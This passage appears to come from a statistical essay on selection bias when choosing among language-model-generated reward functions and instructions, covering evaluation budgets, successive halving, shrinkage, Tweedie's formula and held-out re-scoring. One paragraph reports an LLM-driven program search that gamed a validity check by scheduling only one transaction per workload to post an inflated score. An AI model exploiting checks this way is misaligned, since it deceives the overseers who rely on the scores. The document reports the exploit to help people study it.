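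Ma and colleagues note that programs with different code can do the same thing, so they compared EUREKA's rewards with human-written ones by measuring the correlation between the reward values. Within a pool, the same check can find duplicates that comparing the code would miss. For agreement scores, the designer can count how many pairs two candidates put in the same order, and treat the two as one candidate if they agree on nearly all the pairs.

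Some systems try to keep the pool diverse. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue that EUREKA risks settling too early on one kind of solution because it revises only the best candidate of each round. Their system divides the reward functions among 13 sub-populations and keeps a new function if it scores at least its sub-population's average. With seven generations of 16 candidates, it outperformed EUREKA on simulated driving, humanoid running and a robot-hand task. But it also combined parts of different reward functions, and the results rest on two random seeds, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from diversity.

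### Splitting a fixed budget

So far, adding candidates has not made each score less precise. If each evaluation can score only one candidate, a designer with a fixed number of evaluations has to choose between more candidates and more precise scores.

Suppose the designer can afford 1,600 evaluations, each with a variance of 0.25, which is the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. With N candidates, each gets 1,600/N evaluations, so its score has a noise variance of 0.25 × N/1,600. The winner's expected true gain over the pool mean is τ²/√(τ² + σ²) × κ(N). Adding candidates raises κ(N) but also raises σ. With τ = 0.05, the results are:

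| Candidates | Evaluations each | σ | Winner's true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.119 |
| 64 | 25 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.210 |

The true gain peaks at around 16 candidates. With four, the scores are precise but there are few candidates to choose from, and with 64, the scores are too rough to pick out the best ones. The curve is flat near the peak, so halving or doubling the pool lowers the true gain by less than 0.005. The overstatement keeps growing as the pool grows. At 64 candidates, the winner appears to lead by 0.262, but only a fifth of that lead is real.

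A larger budget should go partly to more candidates and partly to more evaluations of each one. When the budget grows tenfold to 16,000 evaluations, the best pool grows roughly fourfold to about 70 candidates, and each candidate gets more than twice as many evaluations. The winner's true gain is then 0.099.

Experiments on language-model answers show a similar trade-off. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared two ways of picking an answer to mathematics, science and coding problems. One used a quick evaluator to choose among 64 answers. The other used a slower evaluator, which reasons at length before scoring, to choose among eight. The slower evaluator's choices were as good or better for a similar amount of computation. It may also make fewer systematic errors, so the improvement may not come from lower noise alone. Even so, the result is a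 reason not to use all the available computation to generate candidates.

The trade-off is most severe when scoring a candidate requires training a policy. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) treats these full training runs as the main constraint on reward search. In its system, a language-model agent can consult the whole history of scores, training curves and error messages before proposing the next batch, so that fewer runs go to poor candidates.

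A stored dataset removes the constraint. Once a designer has 100 judged pairs, scoring another candidate takes a language-model call and a little computation, and the other candidates lose no evaluations. The noise stays at 0.05 whether there are 16 candidates or 1,000, so the designer's calculation has no peak. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the previous section, the overstatement grows from 0.036 at 16 candidates to 0.066 at 1,000, while the winner's true value rises from 0.672 to 0.732. The larger pool looks worthwhile in this model, but the top score becomes less trustworthy with every batch of candidates, and the advantage disappears if the extra candidates score well mainly because of flaws in the dataset.

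Hu and Tang measured this growth in their instruction-rewriting systems, which reuse the same questions in every round of four rewrites. With 16 questions, the average overstatement rose from 9.1 percentage points in the first round to 13.6 after 11 to 20 rounds, an increase of about half, while the number of rewrites grew more than tenfold. After the same number of rounds, the overstatement was 7.2 points with 64 questions and 1.7 with 256. One possible reason for the slow growth is that an instruction with a lucky score is harder to replace, because a later rewrite has to exceed that inflated score and not just be a better instruction. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate it.

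### Racing and successive halving

An equal split spends as much on hopeless candidates as on contenders. Successive halving scores every candidate roughly, drops the worse half, and spends what it has saved on the rest. The 1,600 evaluations could pay for four rounds of 400:

| Round | Candidates | New evaluations each | Total evaluations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
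| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

The two finalists end with 375 evaluations each instead of 100, which reduces the noise in their scores from 0.05 to 0.026. But the first cut depends on only 25 evaluations per candidate. With a true spread of 0.05, the best of the 16 candidates falls in the bottom half of the first round about one time in five. The finalists' scores are also still too high on average, because lucky early evaluations helped them survive.

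Racing replaces the fixed schedule with statistical tests. *AdaEva* (2026), a method for evaluating algorithms written by language models, has a halving version, which removes a fixed fraction of candidates after a set number of evaluations, and a racing version, which removes a candidate once the accumulated evidence shows that it is inferior. Racing suits a pool with many obvious failures because it can drop them at once, and it can keep two close contenders longer than a schedule would allow. But each test is another chance to drop a good candidate by mistake, so a designer should not set the tests too loosely.

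*ORSO* (2024) applies the same idea to reward functions. It has a language model write a set of them and treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each reward function is a machine, and training a policy on it for a while is a play. One of the rules it tests is explore-then-commit, which samples all the options and then stays with the best. Another, the upper confidence bound, tries the option with the highest plausible value given its results so far, so it favours options that look good or have had few plays. Selection cannot help if no function in the set works, so ORSO also generates new sets.

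When the evaluations are training steps, early elimination relies on early results to predict later ones. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to choose a training setting for image generators and robot controllers. With about half the training needed to try every option, the chosen setting matched or beat the reference in most tasks, but halving missed the best option for one robot task. Halving could likewise eliminate a reward function that produces good results but takes longer to do so. Extra seeds won't prevent this, because the error comes from stopping early.

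Designers can also use fewer evaluations during the search and keep more for the final choice. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied searches over programs that direct a language-model agent. Each search made 80 proposals. Their method evaluates the first few proposals on all 300 tasks and later ones on only 60, then runs successive halving at the end, reusing earlier results. It used about half as many evaluations as scoring every program on every task, and its final programs did better on average in most settings.

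Luo and colleagues also measured the benefit of scoring candidates on the same tasks. For two candidates scored on k shared tasks, the variance of the difference in their scores is

(variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance) / k.

When two candidates are scored on separate tasks, the covariance term vanishes, which makes the comparison noisier if they tend to succeed on the same tasks. Luo and colleagues replayed 24 fully evaluated searches, giving each later program 60 evaluations, and looked at pairs of programs whose full scores differed by at most 0.03. The 60-evaluation scores ranked 73% of these pairs correctly when all the programs shared the same 60 informative tasks, and 67% when each program got its own 60 from a larger set of informative tasks. A designer who races reward functions should therefore give all the survivors of a round the same new pairs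 or starting states.

### EUREKA's 400 candidates

EUREKA's 2023 search used 80 candidates in each of its five runs, and much of the later work adopted that scale. In its 2026 comparison with RF-Agent, *MLREF* still gave RF-Agent 80 updates to match EUREKA's budget.

Ma and colleagues scored each candidate during the search with a single training run, so each score included all the noise from one random seed. If 400 candidates were equally good and independent, the highest score would overstate the winner's true performance by κ(400), or about 2.97 standard deviations of that noise. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, because the candidates differ in quality and the later ones descend from earlier winners.

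Revising a good candidate can also raise the mean of the whole next batch, which a larger first batch cannot do. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates gave better reward functions than one round of 32 on both of their benchmarks. In the normal model, doubling the pool from 16 to 32 raises κ(N) by only 17%, so raising the mean helps more if the revisions are improvements. But the search uses the score to choose which candidate to revise, so a lucky score can lead it in the wrong direction.

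For each final reward function, Ma and colleagues average five newly trained policies instead of using the search score, so a lucky seed in the search does not inflate the final results. Two smaller selection effects may remain. First, they recorded the best of ten checkpoints from each training run, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well in testing. They applied the same rule to every method, so this matters more for the absolute figures than for the comparisons. Second, they usually reported the best of the five search runs. If they picked it by the new five-policy averages, the choice could add at most about 0.52 standard deviations of the single-run noise (κ(5)/√5), far less than 2.97.

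### Calculating the expected best of k runs from logs

A designer who has run a large search can find out what a smaller one would have achieved without running a new search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolution or Illusion?* for three search strategies in which a language model rewrites programs. They ran each strategy 40 times per task, with 200 iterations per run, and calculated the expected best score over all subsets of k runs.

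The calculation starts with the n logged scores sorted from lowest to highest. The i-th score is the best of a subset of k runs when the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 scores below it. Its weight is therefore C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the expected best is the weighted sum of the scores. For scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and k = 2, the best score is 0.9 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.7 in two and 0.6 in one, so the expected best is 0.783. The result becomes less reliable as k approaches n because it depends on a few top runs, and at k = n it is the highest score in the log.

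This calculation gives the expected top score, which equals the expected true value only if the scores have no noise. Two of the three computer-systems tasks in the study are deterministic, so scoring a program again gives the same number. In the third, transaction scheduling, each evaluation draws a random workload, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run before calculating. If a reward designer skipped that step with 16 equally good candidates and noise of 0.05, the calculated curve would climb from 0.60 for one candidate to 0.688 for 16, even though the larger pool contained nothing better.

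The number of runs also changed which strategy looked best. On a task of planning data transfers at low cost, the EvoX strategy came last with one run and first with 40. Comparing two reward-generation systems at a single pool size could be just as misleading, because the system with the better average candidate may have worse top candidates.

The highest score in the transaction task came from a program that scheduled one transaction from each workload of 100 and skipped the other 99. The validity check accepted the program because it didn't test whether the schedule was complete. The score was more than four times that of any program that didn't exploit this gap. Two of the 40 runs of that strategy produced such an exploit. Three runs drawn at random from the 40 would include at least one of those two about 15% of the time, and 20 runs would do so about 76% of the time. Re-evaluating the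 program on new workloads would not have exposed the problem, because it skips transactions in those too.

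## Measuring the noise and shrinking the scores

The overstatement depends on the noise σ and the true spread τ. A designer cannot observe either directly, but can estimate both from the scores and the individual results behind each score, which are usually available. Together, σ and τ determine how far to pull each score toward the pool's mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

### Estimating the noise

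When a score is an average over separate items, the variation among those items gives an estimate of the score's noise. For an accuracy of 0.60 on 100 preference pairs, the standard-error formula used earlier gives a noise variance of about 0.0024. Averaging this variance over all the candidates gives a more stable estimate than using any one candidate's variance.

If all the candidates face the same pairs, the designer needs to measure only the noise they do not share. Hu and Tang do this by comparing candidates two at a time. They take half the per-item variance of the difference between two candidates' results and divide it by the number of items. Suppose that on 24 of 100 pairs, one of two equally accurate candidates is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their results is +1 or −1 on those pairs and 0 on the others, so its variance is 0.24 per pair. Half of that is 0.12,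 and dividing by 100 gives 0.0012. This is half of each candidate's total noise variance of 0.0024, as expected when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

For scores that are not simple averages, the designer can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 100 pairs at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score on the drawn set. After perhaps 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the recomputed scores estimates σ. The draws should match the way the data were generated. If the 100 pairs come from only 15 trajectories, the designer should redraw trajectories instead of pairs, because one odd trajectory affects many pairs. The bootstrap would not help with PROF's main source of noise, since there is only one expert trajectory to redraw.

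When the score comes from a training run, the designer has to repeat some runs with new seeds to measure the noise. With two runs per candidate, half the squared difference between the two results estimates the variance of a single run. Averaging this estimate over 16 candidates gives σ to within about 18%. A score that averages the two runs has half the variance of a single run. A search like EUREKA's, with one run per candidate, provides no estimate of σ.

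### From the noise to the shrinkage factor

The variance of the scores averages τ² + σ², so the designer can find τ² by subtraction:

1. Calculate the mean and the variance of the N scores, dividing by N − 1 for the variance.
2. Subtract σ² from the variance to estimate τ². If the result is negative, use zero.
3. Calculate the shrinkage factor, τ²/(τ² + σ²).
4. Multiply each score's distance from the mean by the factor, and add the result to the mean.

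In the running example, where each candidate has its own 100 pairs, the scores have a variance of 0.005. Subtracting σ² = 0.0025 leaves 0.0025, so the shrinkage factor is 0.5. The top score of 0.725 is 0.125 above the mean of 0.60. Shrinkage halves that lead, so the shrunken score is 0.6625.

If the candidates are scored on the same pairs, the designer should subtract only the noise variance that the candidates do not share. With an error correlation of 0.5, the expected variance of the scores is 0.00375, the sum of a τ² of 0.0025 and unshared noise of 0.00125. Subtracting the full noise variance of 0.0025 would leave half the correct τ² and give a shrinkage factor of one third instead of two thirds. Hu and Tang made this mistake in the pilot estimates for one of their selection rules, and they disclose it in an appendix.

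Shrinkage works because a shrunken score is right on average across candidates that received the same score, provided that the model of the pool is correct, whereas an unbiased score is right on average across repeated scorings of one candidate. Since the designer chooses by looking at the scores, shrunken scores are still right on average for the winners. Among all winners with a shrunken score of 0.66, the true values average 0.66. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind, in which the designer states a prior (a distribution of true values assumed before seeing the scores) and combines it with the scores to get a posterior.

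The designer can use simulation when the selection procedure is too complicated for a formula. Gelman and two colleagues tested a version called the parametric bootstrap in a 2007 paper on decision trees. For a pool of reward functions, the designer would simulate many pools with the estimated σ and τ, apply the actual selection procedure to each, and subtract the simulated winners' average overstatement from the real winner's score.

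Shrinkage never changes which candidate wins when all the scores are equally noisy, because it moves every score toward the same mean by the same proportion. It does change decisions that depend on the winner's value. The hand-written reward function has an accuracy of 0.69, which is below the winner's measured score of 0.725 but above its shrunken score of 0.6625, so the designer should keep the hand-written function. A candidate from this pool would need a score above 0.78 to justify a switch, since 0.78 shrinks to 0.69. Hu and Tang derive the same rule in terms of gains. If proposals are on average 0.09 worse than the existing option, and σ equals τ, a measured gain has to exceed 0.09 before the expected true gain is positive.

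### How well 16 candidates determine the factor

The variance of 16 scores is a rough estimate. If the true factor is 0.5 and the designer knows σ exactly, the estimated factor falls between 0.22 and 0.63 in about two pools out of three. A top score of 0.725 would then shrink to between 0.628 and 0.679. In about 6% of pools, the estimated factor would be zero, and the scores would show no sign of the real differences between candidates. With 100 candidates, the range for the estimated factor narrows to between 0.42 and 0.56. A designer with a small pool can get a better estimate by combining the variances of several earlier pools from the same prompt and model.

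The simple calculation also shrinks too much on average. When the variance happens to be low, dividing σ² by it gives a very large number, and high variances do not make up for this. In the running example, the estimated factor averages about 0.42 before the designer replaces negative values with zero. The James–Stein estimator corrects this. In the version that shrinks toward the pool's mean, with V as the variance of the scores, the factor is

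1 − (N − 3)/(N − 1) × σ²/V.

In the normal model, this estimate averages exactly τ²/(τ² + σ²). For 16 candidates with V = 0.005, it is 0.57 instead of 0.5, and the top score shrinks to 0.671. The estimate is still rough, and would fall between about 0.33 and 0.68 in two pools out of three.

With at least four candidates and equal, independent normal noise, James–Stein shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers the total error across all candidates, not the error in the winner's score. *The projack*, a paper on ranking bias in genetics, lists James–Stein among the standard methods for estimating many noisy means and notes that researchers mainly want estimates for the cases with the strongest evidence. A reward designer likewise mainly needs a good estimate for the winner, because only the winner will be used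 for training.

### Tweedie's formula

Multiplying every lead by one factor is correct if the true values follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula removes that assumption. Robbins reported it in 1956, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for selection. If f(s) is the density of scores at s, meaning how common scores near s are, then for normal noise

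expected true value = s + σ² × (slope of log f at s).

The derivation is short. The density f(s) averages a normal curve over all the possible true values. When s changes, the curve around a true value t changes at a rate equal to its height times (t − s)/σ². Averaging over the true values gives

slope of f at s = f(s) × (expected true value − s)/σ²,

and rearranging gives the formula, because the slope of log f is the slope of f divided by f. If scores become rarer as s rises, there are more candidates just below s that noise could have pushed up than candidates above s that it could have pushed down. The correction is then negative. In the running example, the slope of log f at 0.725 is −0.125/0.005 = −25. Multiplying by σ² = 0.0025 gives a correction of −0.0625, and the result is 0.6625 again.

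Shrinkage by a single factor and Tweedie's formula give different results when the pool is not normal. In the earlier pool of eight broken candidates at 0.50 and eight good ones at 0.70, the top score averages 0.771. Shrinkage by a single factor, with τ = 0.10, gives 0.737, which is still too high. Tweedie's formula gives the correct value, 0.70, because the density of scores near 0.771 depends almost entirely on the good group.

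The formula requires the density of scores, which the designer can estimate from the scores themselves, but not the distribution of true values. The lecture notes *Selective Inference*, by García Rasines, estimate the density by sorting the scores into bins and fitting a polynomial to the logarithm of the counts. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the same approach for genetic variants, which uses information from all the estimated effects, unlike methods that correct each variant on its own. But these applications have many estimates, and the simulation that García Rasines reproduces from Efron fits a fifth-degree polynomial to 1,000 scores at a time. Sixteen scores would leave most bins empty, so with a small pool the designer can do little more than apply the single factor to the candidates that are not obviously broken.

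When the noise is equal, Tweedie's formula also keeps the candidates in the same order. The slope of the corrected value against the score is the posterior variance divided by σ², which cannot be negative. A different prior can therefore change the winner's corrected value but not which candidate wins.

### Scores based on different amounts of data

Unequal noise can change which candidate is chosen. Suppose the pool again has a mean of 0.60 and a true spread of 0.05, and each pair contributes a variance of 0.25. One candidate scores 0.78 on 25 pairs, and another scores 0.72 on 400.

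| Pairs | σ | Shrinkage factor | Score | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.636 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.696 |

The candidate with the lower score is the better choice. In this model, the other candidate has only about a 12% chance of actually being better. Even a perfect score on 25 pairs would shrink to 0.68, which is too low to change the choice.

With these numbers, the factor for n pairs is n/(n + 100). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 100 pairs on which the candidate was right 60% of the time. For the candidate with 25 pairs, the prior has four times the weight of the data.

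A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives a similar example with boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. A chooser who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Shrinkage also fixes a problem from the previous section, where a designer added 100 candidates scored on 25 pairs to 16 candidates scored on 100 pairs. Choosing by raw score lowered the winner's expected true value from 0.662 to 0.656. Choosing by shrunken score raises it to about 0.668, because a new candidate wins only when its lead is large enough to outweigh its noise.

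When the noise varies between candidates, the designer can estimate τ² by subtracting the average of their noise variances from the variance of the scores. Alternatively, the designer can fit the mean and τ together by maximum likelihood, which gives more weight to the precise scores.

### The dispute over a further correction for selection

The shrinkage formula does not contain N, so a score of 0.725 shrinks to 0.6625 whether it is the highest of 16 or the only score, as long as the prior is the same. This seems odd because the top score's overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Dawid set out the puzzle in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes and argued that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same for a quantity chosen in advance and for one chosen because its result looked good. He also thought that many convenient priors make this true only by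 assuming more than anyone knows.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked the claim by simulation. He drew sets of ten treatments in which the noise variance was four times the variance of the true values, so the correct factor was 0.2. He took a random treatment from each of 500 sets and the one with the highest result from each of another 500. The slope of true value against result was 0.19 for the random treatments and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher results and higher true values, but a given result implied the same true value in both groups. A larger pool produces a larger overstatement because its top score is higher, and the formula already subtracts more from higher scores.

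Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why the other nine results do not matter in this model. Stating a normal prior with a known mean and variance amounts to having already seen thousands of true values, so nine more noisy results add almost nothing.

A reward designer doesn't have such knowledge. Senn's 2008 paper gives a more realistic model in which the treatments belong to a class, such as a family of similar drugs, whose average is unknown, so the other results help to estimate it. In his example, the prior mean is 0, the top result is 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the treatments are independent, the estimate for the top one is 2 however many there are. If members of a class are identical, the formula gives 1.27 for five treatments and 1.01 for 100. If members differ enough, the estimate can rise above 2, because the others'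 average of 1 suggests that the whole class is better than expected. In every case, once the top result and the others' average are known, the fact that the top result ranked highest doesn't change the estimate.

Candidates that one language model writes from one prompt resemble such a class. Estimating the mean and τ from the pool is a simple way to use the other 15 scores. Shrinking the winner's score already corrects for having chosen it, so the designer should not subtract a second correction. Subtracting another 0.0625 from the shrunken score of 0.6625 would give 0.60, as if the winner were no better than average.

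*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows that whether a Bayesian must adjust for selection depends on how selection happens. According to the paper, adjustment is necessary when the quantity is a fixed constant or when the prior is meant to be uninformative. In a simulation where each selected quantity was a fresh draw from the prior, ordinary 95% intervals contained 888 of the 932 selected values, or 95.3%, with no adjustment.

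García Rasines illustrates the distinction with university admissions. Suppose a university sees only the exam grades of the students it admitted. The ordinary posterior is correct for estimating each student's ability, because selection favors grades that are high relative to ability but also makes able students more common among those admitted, and the two effects cancel. To estimate the average ability of the whole school, the university must divide the likelihood by the probability of admission, since the low grades are missing.

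Choosing from a pool is like estimating each student's ability, because every candidate has its own true value and the designer keeps all the scores. The situation is different when a designer scores one reward function on one set of pairs after another and records only the first result above 0.65. The remedy then is to keep every result and average them. Senn similarly warns that if someone splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups and reports the highest group average, a Bayesian must account for that selection.

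The dispute has not ended. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?* (Harville, 2022) considers an alternative to the conventional view for data that an analyst sees only if they fall in a known set. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, selection models built on many independent observations behave like normal ones, which gives some reason to expect that lessons from the normal examples extend to other kinds of data. Neither paper gives the designer a reason to correct the scores twice when every score is available and the prior fits the pool.

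### When the prior is wrong

Commenting on Senn's 2013 article, Dawid wrote that selecting the best result can make Bayesian conclusions much more sensitive to the prior. In the running example, this happens because an error in the shrinkage factor changes a candidate's estimate in proportion to its signed distance from the mean. For a candidate picked at random, that distance averages zero, so the errors cancel over many picks. The winner is 0.125 above the mean on average, so over many picks the error biases its estimate in one direction.

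If the designer assumes τ = 0.10 when it is really 0.05, the factor becomes 0.8 and the winner's estimate is 0.70 instead of 0.6625. The designer would then replace the hand-written function with a worse one. If the designer assumes τ = 0.025, the estimate is 0.625, which is too low. People often choose a very wide prior to appear neutral, but this gives a factor close to 1, which leaves the estimate at about 0.725 and the optimizer's curse almost uncorrected. A wide prior is a strong claim here, because it implies that the candidates' true scores differ so much that noise hardly matters.

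Underestimating the noise causes a similar problem. Suppose a designer's file contains 200 pairs, but they are 100 pairs entered twice. The calculated noise variance is then 0.00125 instead of 0.0025. Subtracting it gives an estimate of τ² that is too large, and the factor rises to 0.75. The winner's estimate becomes 0.694, which is just high enough to make the designer switch wrongly.

A normal prior can also shrink the score of a rare, excellent candidate too much. Suppose most of the pool is near 0.60, but one candidate has a true accuracy of 0.76 and also scores 0.76. A shrinkage factor of 0.5 lowers its score to 0.68, so the designer rejects a real improvement over 0.69. The designer can't distinguish such a candidate from a lucky one by the scores alone, so the candidate is worth scoring again on fresh data before it is rejected.

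Even a correct prior makes the estimates accurate only on average. García Rasines calculates how often 90% intervals contain the true value when an analyst keeps only positive results. The rate averages 90% over the prior, but it varies much more with the true value than it would without selection. A poor candidate selected by luck is likely to have an interval that is too high.

The designer therefore has to justify the prior with data where possible. Earlier pools with precise scores are the best source if the task, prompt and language model are similar. Without such pools, it helps to repeat the calculation for several plausible values of τ. If the decision to switch changes across these values, the designer needs more data.

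### Shrinkage inside a self-rewriting loop

Hu and Tang offer the most direct test of these methods on text written by language models, though they test rewritten instructions rather than reward functions. In their main experiments, a Qwen language model sorts questions or bank customers' messages into categories, or solves school mathematics problems. They use the loop described earlier, with four rewrites per round and 600 held-out items.

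In their model, the individual and shared errors in a measured gain call for different amounts of shrinkage:

expected true gain = μ + B × (measured gain − round's average) + A × (round's average − μ).

Here μ is the average true gain of a rewrite, known from elsewhere. B is the shrinkage factor calculated from the individual noise alone, and A equals τ²/(τ² + individual noise variance + K × shared noise variance), where K is the number of rewrites in a round.

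The same formula applies to a pool of reward functions scored on the same pairs. Suppose the designer knows from earlier work that such pools have a true mean of 0.60, but the 16 candidates in this pool average 0.64. With an error correlation of 0.5, B is 0.67 and A is only 0.11, so only about 0.004 of the extra 0.04 is likely to be real. The rest is probably due to an easy set of pairs. Without an outside value for the mean, the designer can shrink each candidate's lead over the others but not the pool's average.

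Hu and Tang estimated B from the loop's own item-by-item results, using only the current and earlier rounds. With 16 selection items, the winners' measured advantages over the other rewrites were 5.0 percentage points too high on average. After shrinkage, the mean advantage was within 0.6 points of the held-out mean. This is good evidence that the correction can be estimated from item-level logs. The correction is much less reliable for one winner than for the average over many, because the estimate of B from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The test also used rewrites from loops that had selected on 256 items, which makes it easier than correcting a loop that had only 16 from the start.

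A pre-registered study, with its design fixed in advance, measured how much whole runs overstated their results. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each and 20 rounds per run. When the loop selected on 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

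GEPA, an established program that improves instructions by reflecting on failures, also produced validation scores that overstated its gains when it used 16 validation items. On the question-sorting task, the validation score implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On the banking task, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the normal model predicted. One likely reason is that GEPA builds its pool of candidates by repeatedly selecting on the same items, whereas the formula assumes the items haven't already been used for selection. Reward searches that revise their best candidates also reuse items this way, so a designer should treat the formula's result for them as a low estimate.

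### Acceptance rules and the 64-item audit

Stricter rules for accepting a new version might improve the final result as well as the forecast. Hu and Tang tested three such rules against the greedy rule, which keeps any rewrite that scores higher than the current version. The first, a Bayesian rule, requires a positive expected gain after shrinkage. The second, a significance test, requires strong evidence that the rewrite is better. The third chooses a rewrite using half the items and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.

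None of them beat greedy selection over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average (standard error 1.1), and the split-half rule finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Both differences are small enough to be chance. The significance test did clearly worse on question sorting, by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models tested, because it rejected many rewrites that were real improvements.

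The Bayesian rule had done better in single decisions. When each decision used 16 fresh items, the greedy rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly by accepting far fewer rewrites. Over a whole run, the lock-in described earlier may be enough to make the greedy rule stricter. The Bayesian rule also relied on priors from pilot runs. It did worst on mathematics, where the prior came from only one pilot run and it finished 5.7 points below greedy. A one-time choice from a pool of reward functions is closer to the single decisions, so the whole-run results are mostly a warning for searches with many rounds.

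Shrinkage was more useful for reporting the final gain. Hu and Tang compared several estimates of the gain over the starting instruction, using 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error below is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and scatter.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
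| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error with no drawback, but the average was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Shrinkage lowered scores too much in question sorting, where the first rewrites were large real improvements, and too little on the other tasks, where reusing the items had built up an error shared by all the rewrites. Under greedy selection, the average error in a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

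The audit scores only the starting instruction and the current one, on items not used in selection. With 64 items it takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score rewrites. It removes the bias without a prior, but its typical error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Their tasks use fixed scoring rules, whereas a trained policy's result varies with the seed, so auditing a reward function would need repeated training runs as well as more items.

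## Re-estimating the chosen candidate on fresh data

Shrinkage corrects the winner's score only as well as the prior fits the pool of candidates. To avoid relying on a prior, the designer can score the chosen candidate again on held-out data that wasn't used to choose it, and report the new score.

The new score is free of the selection effect because the first data set alone decided which candidate won. For any candidate,

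average fresh score when it wins = average fresh score overall = true value.

The left equality holds because the fresh noise is independent of the noise that helped the candidate win. The right equality holds because the scores are unbiased. Neither equality depends on the size of the pool, the shape of the noise or the rule for choosing. The fresh score still includes any systematic error.

In the running example, the winner's score should fall by about 0.06 on fresh pairs, which is the average overstatement. A fall of that size doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. With 400 fresh pairs, the fall varies between searches with a standard deviation of about 0.047. A fall of more than about 0.16 would be reason to look for another cause, such as fresh pairs that show a different kind of behaviour.

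### What to keep apart

Fresh pairs are not independent of the pairs used for choosing if the two sets share trajectories. Suppose 15 trajectories supply all 105 possible pairs, and the designer sets half the pairs aside at random. Almost every trajectory then appears in both halves, so one odd trajectory can inflate the same candidate's score in both the choice and the re-estimate. The designer should instead divide the trajectories, for example into groups of eight and seven, and use only pairs within a group. This gives 28 pairs for choosing and 21 for re-estimation, and leaves the 56 pairs that cross the groups unused.

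When scoring a candidate involves training a policy, the re-estimate needs new training seeds as well as new test episodes. New episodes alone give an unbiased estimate for the particular policy that the search trained. But the true value of a reward function is an average over training seeds, and more episodes don't remove the luck of one training run.

Examples in the language model's prompt also count as used data. If the designer shows the model ten judged pairs, or tells it which pairs the last batch got wrong, the model can write programs that fit those pairs. In Hu and Tang's first experiments, the failures shown to the rewriting model came from the selection set. For their pre-registered study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items. They also kept their 600 held-out items out of both selection and feedback. A reward designer needs the same separation, and loses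 it by editing the prompt after seeing the held-out results.

### Splitting 100 pairs or collecting more

Suppose there are only 100 judged pairs, and the designer scores all 16 candidates on the same ones. We treat the candidates' errors as independent to keep the figures comparable with the running example. If the designer chooses on 50 pairs instead of 100, the winner's expected gain over the pool mean drops from 0.062 to 0.051. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would drop from 0.072 to 0.062. The other 50 pairs give an unbiased estimate for the winner, with a standard error of about 0.07.

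Splitting the pairs this way is a poor choice. The uncorrected score on all 100 pairs has a typical error (root-mean-square, as before) of 0.074, including its bias. The split removes the bias but barely reduces the typical error, and the designer gets a worse candidate. Choosing on 80 pairs keeps more of the gain, 0.059, but the estimate from the remaining 20 has a standard error of 0.11. If the prior is right, shrinking the score from all 100 pairs gives a typical error of only 0.035, and an estimate from fresh data needs 200 fresh pairs to match that.

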